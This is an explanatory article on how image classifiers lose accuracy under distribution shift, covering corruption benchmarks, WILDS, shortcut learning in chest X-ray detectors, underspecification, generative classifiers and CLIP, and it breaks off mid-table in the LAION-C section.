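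The equivariant network's advantage shrank by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. When Hölzl and colleagues first trained both networks on ImageNet, the equivariant one was 2.8 points behind on the nine datasets and 4.5 points behind on ImageNetV2. Its predictions were only slightly more stable, because its final layer could still use the orientation. They stayed the same after a quarter-turn for 69% of images, against 66% for the ordinary network. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies raised its figure to 90% but lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points. The built-in symmetry mainly helped the network learn from few examples rather than resist small changes.

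### Noise, blur, weather and compression

Photographs also vary in quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
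- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the validation set. Researchers are supposed to test on these images without training on the same corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not necessarily perform well on others, so a high score after such training would be weak evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

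Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

If a classifier's five error rates on fog add up to 2.4 and AlexNet's add up to 3.6, the classifier's corruption error on fog is 2.4/3.6, or 67%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 types of corruption. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

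A low mCE may only mean that a classifier makes fewer errors on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative mCE, which measures how much the corruptions raise a network's error rate above its rate on clean images, as a percentage of the same increase for AlexNet.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
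| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it lost slightly more accuracy to the corruptions. Years of progress on clean images had also reduced errors on corrupted ones, but had not made networks more resistant to corruption. The later designs in the table improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 lost less accuracy to the corruptions than ResNet-50, even though it was less accurate on clean images.

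Error scores divided by AlexNet's errors don't show how large the losses were. Zhang reports that a ResNet-50's unnormalized average error rate on ImageNet-C was 60.6%, about two and a half times its rate on clean images. Blurring before downsampling reduced the ImageNet-C error rate to 58.1%. The most severe corruptions nearly destroy the picture, so a person would also get some of those images wrong.

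Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a gentler companion to ImageNet-C, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image slowly changed size, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. VGG networks did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C's corrupted images but were sometimes just as stable under the slight changes in ImageNet-P.

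### Unusual settings, drawings and hard photographs

Larger changes affect the scene itself. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) explains that cows usually stand in green pastures, so a classifier can score well by associating grass with "cow". A test set in which cows also usually stand on grass will not expose this shortcut. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as an attempt to break such associations with new crowdsourced photographs that control the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

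Two other test sets replace photographs with other kinds of picture. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) describes ImageNet-R as a collection of art, cartoons, sketches and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch as sketches and line drawings. Their labels come from ImageNet, so a classifier should still label a drawing of a penguin "king penguin".

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded which connections in a layer contributed most to the result for each class, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. In a ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 for ordinary ImageNet images and 0.078 for the renditions in ImageNet-R. The network uses more similar connections across classes for renditions, which would make the classes easier to confuse. The comparison is rough because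 ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs, also from 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many candidates from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded a photograph if either network labelled it correctly in any of ten crops or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the final set.

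A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal images of the same classes. This drop is partly due to selection, because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong, so the score does not estimate accuracy on new photographs from the web. In the dragonfly example, the filter removed 89% of the candidates because the networks had recognised them or come fairly close to doing so.

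The other part of the drop reflects weaknesses that networks share. DenseNet-121, which played no role in selecting the photographs, scored about 2%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%, and later models have scored far higher. Graduate students scored roughly 90%, by the researchers' estimate, so most of the photographs are clear enough for people to recognize. Comparisons between networks need some care because the selected photographs are hardest for networks whose mistakes resemble those of a ResNet-50.

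### How much does texture explain?

An influential account attributes these losses to classifiers recognising objects mainly by surface texture, while people rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2019 after replacing the textures in ImageNet pictures, as Hendrycks and colleagues report. A classifier that relies on texture will label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as "elephant". This would explain why classifiers have trouble with drawings, which keep an object's outline but lose its fur or bark. It would also help explain errors caused by noise and blur, which damage fine texture more than overall shape.

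To reduce reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted training images in the styles of various artworks, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training a ResNet-50 on these images together with the originals lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. This was one of the larger improvements in their experiments, about three times that from a method that evens out contrast. Greater reliance on shape may not explain the improvement, because the repainted images also add variety to the training data, and variety alone might help with noise and blur.

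On ImageNet-A, the same kind of training added only 0.13 percentage points to the baseline accuracy of 2.2%. Texture cannot be the main obstacle there, unless the repainting failed to remove the classifier's reliance on it. Hendrycks and colleagues examined tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found classifiers relying on colour and texture, but they also found many errors caused by the background or by overly broad concepts. Classifiers associated wood with nails and snow with shovels, and mistook bicycles for tricycles. In successive frames of one swimming alligator, the predictions jumped between unrelated classes, and other pictures of it were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

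Texture bias does not explain the errors caused by one-pixel shifts either. Shifting a photograph by a pixel leaves its textures and shapes unchanged, so a classifier that consistently relied on one or the other would label it the same way.

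## What happens when data come from another hospital, camera or year?

Testing a classifier on blurred, shifted or specially selected photographs shows what it is sensitive to, but not how much accuracy it loses in ordinary use. There, the data change because a tumour detector goes to a new hospital, someone installs a new camera, or years pass. Results on artificial changes don't reliably carry over to these everyday changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that made classifiers more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

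### Ten datasets with real changes

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the source or make-up of the data changes as it would in use. Every example carries a label for its domain, meaning the hospital, camera, region or user it came from. In some tasks, all the test domains are new. In others, the test domains also occur in training, and the score is the accuracy on whichever domain does worst. Koh and colleagues trained standard networks on all ten, with these results on four of them:

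| Task | Change | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: find tumours in tissue | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam: name the animal | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW: name the land use | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| CivilComments: find toxic comments | Worst group of comments | Accuracy | 92.2% (all comments) | 56.0% |

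In Camelyon17, the network classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The network's margin over guessing was less than half as large at the new hospital as at the hospitals it was trained on. Earlier research on similar slides suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

The photographs in iWildCam come from fixed, motion-activated cameras, each with its own background, light and angle. Even after training on more than 200 cameras, the network did worse on new ones. For each species, macro F1 combines the share of its appearances that the network finds with the share of its reported sightings that are correct. It then averages the scores across species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

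For FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained networks on satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 or later. In one result, accuracy on the later images was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer training images. The gap between regions appeared only on the later images, so the change in time reduced accuracy more in some regions than in others.

A lower score can also mean that the new data are harder for any classifier. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the ears harder to pick out whatever the training data. To check this for FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained another network on a mixture that included later images. It reached 48.6% in the worst region, so most of the drop came from the training data, not the difficulty of the test. For iWildCam they divided the cameras at random, so neither group should be harder.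 The Camelyon17 scores come from different hospitals, so a harder test hospital could explain part of that drop.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in performance, so these figures don't show how much a typical change lowers performance. They left out others, such as object recognition for driving in new locations, where performance fell only slightly. Data on police stops in New York showed large differences in accuracy between racial groups, but training only on the groups with the worst results didn't help, so the shift was not the cause.

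In CivilComments, the text task, the test comments come from the same source as the training comments. A classifier trained on its 448,000 online comments can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, and then flag harmless remarks about that group. The score is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of 16 categories, which are the toxic and the harmless comments about each of eight groups. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but the classifier would make far more errors on a website where the worst-scoring category is common. On Amazon reviews, a network that predicts star ratings was right 71.9% of the time on average, but only 53.8% of the time for the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy. These results were similar whether or not the network had trained on other reviews by the same people.

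### Training methods that mostly failed

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the domain labels. CORAL pushes the features towards the same means and covariances in every domain. IRM penalises features whose best classification layer differs between domains. Group DRO minimises the error on whichever domain is currently worst.

The three methods scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% at Camelyon17's new hospital, all below the 70.3% of ordinary training. They were also slightly worse than ordinary training on FMoW. They clearly helped only on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56.0% to 70.0% by giving more weight to the rarer comments. This approach requires knowing the relevant groups before training, and a new hospital is not among the groups in the training data.

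Changing the network's design has helped slightly. Hölzl and colleagues trained their rotation-equivariant network on a different set of tissue patches and tested it on Camelyon17, where it beat an ordinary ConvNeXt by 2.25 points.

### How a network can recognise the hospital instead of the disease

One reason for such drops is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. The texture bias proposed for ImageNet classifiers would be one example. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists others from medicine, such as the pen marks doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions.

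In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

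However, the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score can exceed both only if the network ranks pairs of X-rays from different hospitals more accurately than pairs from the same hospital. The mixed pairs were easy because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's.

Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the image, predicts pneumonia well. If a is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the share of X-rays without pneumonia that do, this rule's AUC is (1 + a − b)/2, counting ties as half. In the full collection, a is 0.915 and b is 0.201, so the AUC is 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for the rule on their test set.

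The network could easily learn to use this rule. A separate network trained to predict the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Removing the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital, since it could be predicted from most regions of an NIH image alone.

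Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5% and the number of patients the same.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was correlated with the hospital an X-ray came from, the higher the network scored on the ordinary test. The lower scores in Indiana are less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Each AUC therefore has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

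In the original comparison, the main harm was a misleading test score. The network trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), but much worse than its test score of 0.931 suggested. The labels may also have contributed to the gap, because a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

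Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that these teams had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

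"AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" rebuilt a dataset like those used in earlier studies, with 408 positive X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian X-rays, where positive and negative images came from the same region, also did badly on the first dataset. Using simpler networks did not reduce the loss, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

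DeGrave and colleagues edited images to find the cues the networks used. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a smaller effect. This test used a single pair of images, but maps of the most influential pixels also often highlighted the markers, as well as the image edges and the shoulders. The networks also used the lungs to some extent, so they had probably learned some real signs of disease.

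Testing at another hospital exposes many shortcuts but can miss the ones that work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that detectors of collapsed lungs did worse without the images that show drains. Since drains accompany the condition in any hospital, a detector that relies on them could still pass a test at another hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that such a detector might miss the condition in emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

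These COVID-19 detectors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test. Better data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets medical professionals curated. More data of the same kind may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which proposes checking the images automatically before training.

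Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of X-rays from one institution. The first set, which ended in February 2021, had also supplied the detector's training data, and the AUC on it was 0.76. On the second set, which continued until January 2022, the AUC was 0.67. The drop alone does not show whether a shortcut caused it.

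### Equal on the test, different in use

A network trained to maximise its test score should learn any shortcut that raises that score, as identifying the hospital did in pneumonia detection. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently on other data.

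Suppose every X-ray with pneumonia showed both a cloudy lung and a certain metal token, and no other X-ray showed either. A network could get a perfect test score by relying on the lung or the token. Nothing in the training data favours the lung, so which one the network uses depends on incidental choices such as its random starting parameters.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, but changed the seed only for the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, with each ImageNet-C corruption at its most severe level.

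| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted images, so an engineer could not have picked the best copy using the usual test. The variation on ObjectNet was much smaller, though still larger than chance errors would produce. On all of these tests, accuracy fell on average by far more than the copies differed from each other. Underspecification therefore explains why some networks do worse than others under a shift, but it doesn't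 explain most of the accuracy they all lose.

The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network, with different random seeds, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies gave equally reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. Only 287 photographs came from that camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a statistical test suggests that the small sample doesn't fully explain it. The random seed also affected how strongly language networks relied on gender stereotypes.

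Koh and colleagues found less of this variation in WILDS. With the two tasks scored on small groups left out, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.6 points on the shifted tests and 2.0 on the ordinary ones. They suggest that training on several domains, and choosing settings with validation data from another domain, may have reduced the variation. A hospital can similarly compare candidate networks on its own labelled cases before it adopts one.

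### Generative classifiers as a remedy

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. A discriminative network can do this with any cue that separates the classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead trained networks to learn p(x|y), the probability of the whole image given its label. Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier, which picks the label with the largest value of

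p(x|y) × p(y)

where p(y) is how common the label is. If dogs and cats are equally common, the classifier answers "dog" when the photograph is more probable as a picture of a dog than as a picture of a cat.

For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a photograph, the program adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise, once assuming the picture shows a dog and once assuming it shows a cat. It repeats this with many samples of noise and chooses the class with the smaller average error. For text, the program puts a marker for each class in turn before the comment and uses a language model to compute the probability of the words that follow.

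Generative classifiers may rely less on shortcuts because they keep learning from examples that a shortcut already classifies correctly. Once a discriminative network can use a shortcut to label most of its training examples, its error on them is close to zero, and they barely change its parameters any further. A generative model must still learn to model the rest of the image. Li and colleagues found this pattern on CivilComments, where the training signal from the majority of comments quickly vanished for the discriminative network but not for the generative one. Training a discriminative network to predict the text as well did not help, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the text separately for each class.

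They tested the idea on three WILDS tasks and two other benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The shifted score is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, in the lowest-scoring region in later years for FMoW, and on the lowest-scoring group for the other three. "Best alternative" is the highest score among three existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

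| Benchmark | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted: standard | Shifted: best alternative | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

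The generative classifier had the highest score on shifted data in all five tasks. Camelyon17 is the most encouraging of the realistic tasks, because the gap between the familiar hospitals and the new one shrank from 16.9 points to 7.5. The score of 90.8% also means that the new hospital's slides are not inherently very hard to classify. On FMoW, the gap grew slightly, from 23.6 points to 27.0, so the generative model was more accurate overall but no less affected by the shift.

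The other results need qualification. On CelebA, the generative classifier beat simply rebalancing the training data by half a point. On CivilComments, it lost almost 11 points of average accuracy, and its 61.4% is below the 70.0% that Group DRO reached in WILDS, although that network had already trained on other text. The image models also used a compression network that had trained on outside data. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple method fitted to each dataset, the shifted score on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, still far above the alternatives, and the shifted score on Camelyon17 rose to 93.8%.

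Simulations by Li and colleagues show when generative classifiers should fail. They trained two simple classifiers, one generative and one discriminative, on data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and more than a thousand noise features. The generative classifier hardly relied on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative one needed thousands to reach that point. But when the reliable feature was made four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one. Generative classifiers rely most on the features that are most consistent within a class, and a metal token that looks the same in every X-ray from one hospital could be more consistent than the signs of pneumonia.

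Computation is the more immediate obstacle. An ordinary network classifies a satellite image in one pass, but the generative classifier needs 100 passes for each of FMoW's 62 classes and 400 more for each of the five leading candidates, or 8,200 in total.

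## Do larger models and more training data close the gap?

Models trained on far more images lose less accuracy under many shifts, and the best now match or beat people at recognising some badly distorted pictures. They still do worse on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Part of their improvement on older tests may come from web training data that already include drawings, blur and compression. The newest multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, answer easy questions correctly on almost every try, but they are less dependable when they must be right on repeated tries and on slightly changed versions of a question.

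### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines that fit the scores on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets belong to a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared a wide range of models and found that accuracy on shifted data was strongly correlated with ordinary test accuracy. The shifts included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, FMoW's satellite images and iWildCam's animal photographs. Researchers often draw the line on the Φ⁻¹ scale used above for ImageNetV2, where it has the form

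Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

For ResNet-152 and AlexNet on ImageNetV2, a is about 0.95 and b about −0.3.

If most models lie on such a line, a new training method can raise accuracy under shift simply by raising ordinary accuracy. In 2020 Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness to separate the two effects:

effective robustness of f = A_OOD(f) − β(A_ID(f))

Here A_ID and A_OOD are the model's ordinary and shifted accuracy, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-152 scores 67.0%, and the line fitted to the raw percentages predicts 66.7%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. AlexNet scores 44.0%, and the line predicts 42.5%, so its effective robustness is 1.5 points.

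Some recent papers use "effective robustness" to mean a simple ratio, shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. This ratio and the original measure can rank models differently. ResNet-152 has a higher ratio than AlexNet (0.86 against 0.78) but lower effective robustness in the original sense. Ponnock, who uses the ratio and points out the difference, trained small vision transformers to imitate where another network looks in an image. Across 15 runs, the ratio rose almost perfectly in step with the length of training, while effective robustness in the original sense fell.

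Accuracy on shifted data does not always track ordinary accuracy. The ResNet-50 copies that differed only in their random seed had nearly equal ordinary accuracy but quite different accuracy on pixelated images. Ponnock also cites Andreassen and colleagues, who found that pretrained models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning, and Lin and Heckel, who saw shifted accuracy fall late in training while ordinary accuracy was still rising slowly.

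### What the line can hide

A classifier that relies more on a shortcut should score higher on the ordinary test and lower where the shortcut fails. If shortcuts were common, classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy might therefore have lower accuracy under shift, and the line relating the two would slope downwards. The line slopes upwards, which many researchers have taken as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

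Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the choice of test data instead. If a classifier associates cows with grass, new photographs will reveal this only if they show cows somewhere else. They identified when a shift reveals reliance on such a shortcut, and showed that the upward line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line. They recommend looking for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

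Despite this criticism, the line is still useful for predicting accuracy on new data of the kind the test contains, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts that the test never disturbs.

Average accuracy on a shifted test set can also hide failures on some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 networks per dataset and searched each shifted test set for a large group of examples on which the networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They counted a group if the correlation between the networks' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the group was below −0.3.

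| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest group where better networks did worse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Terra Incognita (animals at a new camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

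The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the group of 55,000. Better networks can do worse on that group, which is three-quarters of the images, and still do better overall, because small losses on most images can be outweighed by large gains on the rest. Suppose one network scores 62% on three-quarters of the X-rays and 50% on the others, while a second scores 60% and 80%. The second network does slightly worse on most of the X-rays, but its overall accuracy is 65%, compared with 59% for the first.

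Searching so many possible groups could turn up a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the groups with one set of networks and measured the correlation on others. Random groups kept the positive correlation, and groups of the most often misclassified images had almost none, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation either. People can also make some sense of the groups. The one from Terra Incognita included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out tended to show centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, the networks that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

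A correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy falls as the networks improve, not the size of the drop. A hospital would need the actual accuracies to know whether the better network is a worse choice for those patients.

### What changed with CLIP

Training on more data helps under many shifts. BiT, which is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on more data, scored twice as high on ObjectNet, but still 34 points below its accuracy on ordinary test images.

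CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and their captions on the web instead of from images labeled with a fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for text. Training compares each image with many captions and adjusts both networks so that the image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the others.

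To classify a photograph x, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then calculates

p(y|x) = exp(cos(I(x), T(y))/γ) / Σₖ exp(cos(I(x), T(k))/γ)

where I(x) is the output for the image, T(y) is the output for the text about class y, cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and γ is a number learned in training. This is the softmax function again, with similarities in place of logits. Researchers call the result zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

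In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of CLIP on several of the shifted test sets. They also tried more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP or its answers during use, without correct labels. The table shows three of these methods.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
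| CLIP | 66.7% | 60.9% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 25.5% |
| CLIP with TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| CLIP with BATCLIP | 66.9% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 76.0% | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| CLIP with R-TPT | 68.7% | 62.8% | 53.1% | 76.2% | 46.4% | 4.5% |

The ImageNetV2 line predicts 1.11 × 66.7 − 20.2 = 53.9% for CLIP without adjustment. CLIP scores 60.9%, so its effective robustness is about 7 points, compared with 0.3 for ResNet-152. The contrast is larger on ImageNet-A, where a ResNet-50 scores only 2.2% and CLIP scores 47.9%, even though the ResNet-50 is about nine points more accurate than this CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images. Some of that difference arises because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that ResNet-50s misclassified. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, so CLIP's high score on it does not mean that art is easier for CLIP to classify than photographs.

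The adjustments mostly raise ordinary and shifted accuracy together. TPS makes altered copies of each test photograph, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and uses them to correct the numbers that represent each class's text. It adds three points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 but nearly four on ordinary images. Measured against the same line, its effective robustness is about 6 points, slightly less than plain CLIP's. On ImageNet-A, it adds over ten points. No method was best under every shift, and R-TPT, which was designed to resist deliberate attacks, lost nearly all its accuracy on corrupted images.

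This version of CLIP still handles corrupted images poorly, and its accuracy falls by 41 points on ImageNet-C. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) suggest that learning from captions makes CLIP focus on what a picture is about and keep less of its fine visual detail. When noise disturbs that detail, the numbers CLIP uses to represent the image can move closer to those for the text of a wrong class. They combined CLIP with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without text, and made two changes to how CLIP adapts during use. The resulting method beat the best comparable one on ImageNet-C by 4.8 points. This fits their explanation, though better features of any kind might also have helped.

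### Better generalisation or more familiar test images?

CLIP may have learned concepts that carry over to new kinds of picture, which would explain its scores on drawings and odd photographs. Alternatively, its training data may have contained so many of these images that the test images were not new to it. Sketches of penguins, for example, are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from, but rare in ImageNet.

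LAION is a public collection of web images and captions that researchers use to train models like CLIP. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched it for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression, which is evidence that ImageNet-C overlaps with LAION. They also cite two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which showed the same overlap for test sets defined by a style of image, such as sketches.

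Overlap alone does not show how much of CLIP's advantage comes from having seen such images. The ImageNet-C scores suggest that exposure isn't enough, since blurred and compressed pictures are common on the web and the small CLIP still handles corruption badly. The explanation hardly matters to a shop that sorts customers' sketches and benefits from a model that has seen many sketches. It matters much more to someone who wants to know how a model will handle an unforeseen change, because if the advantage comes from exposure, high scores on familiar changes are poor evidence of how it will do.

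### LAION-C

To test web-trained models on unfamiliar changes, Li, Klein and colleagues invented six distortions that should be very rare on the web. They applied each one at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, producing about 131,000 images. They also merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so that people could take the same test. Guessing at random among the 16 classes would score about 6%.

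The table gives the accuracy of a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on images with these distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
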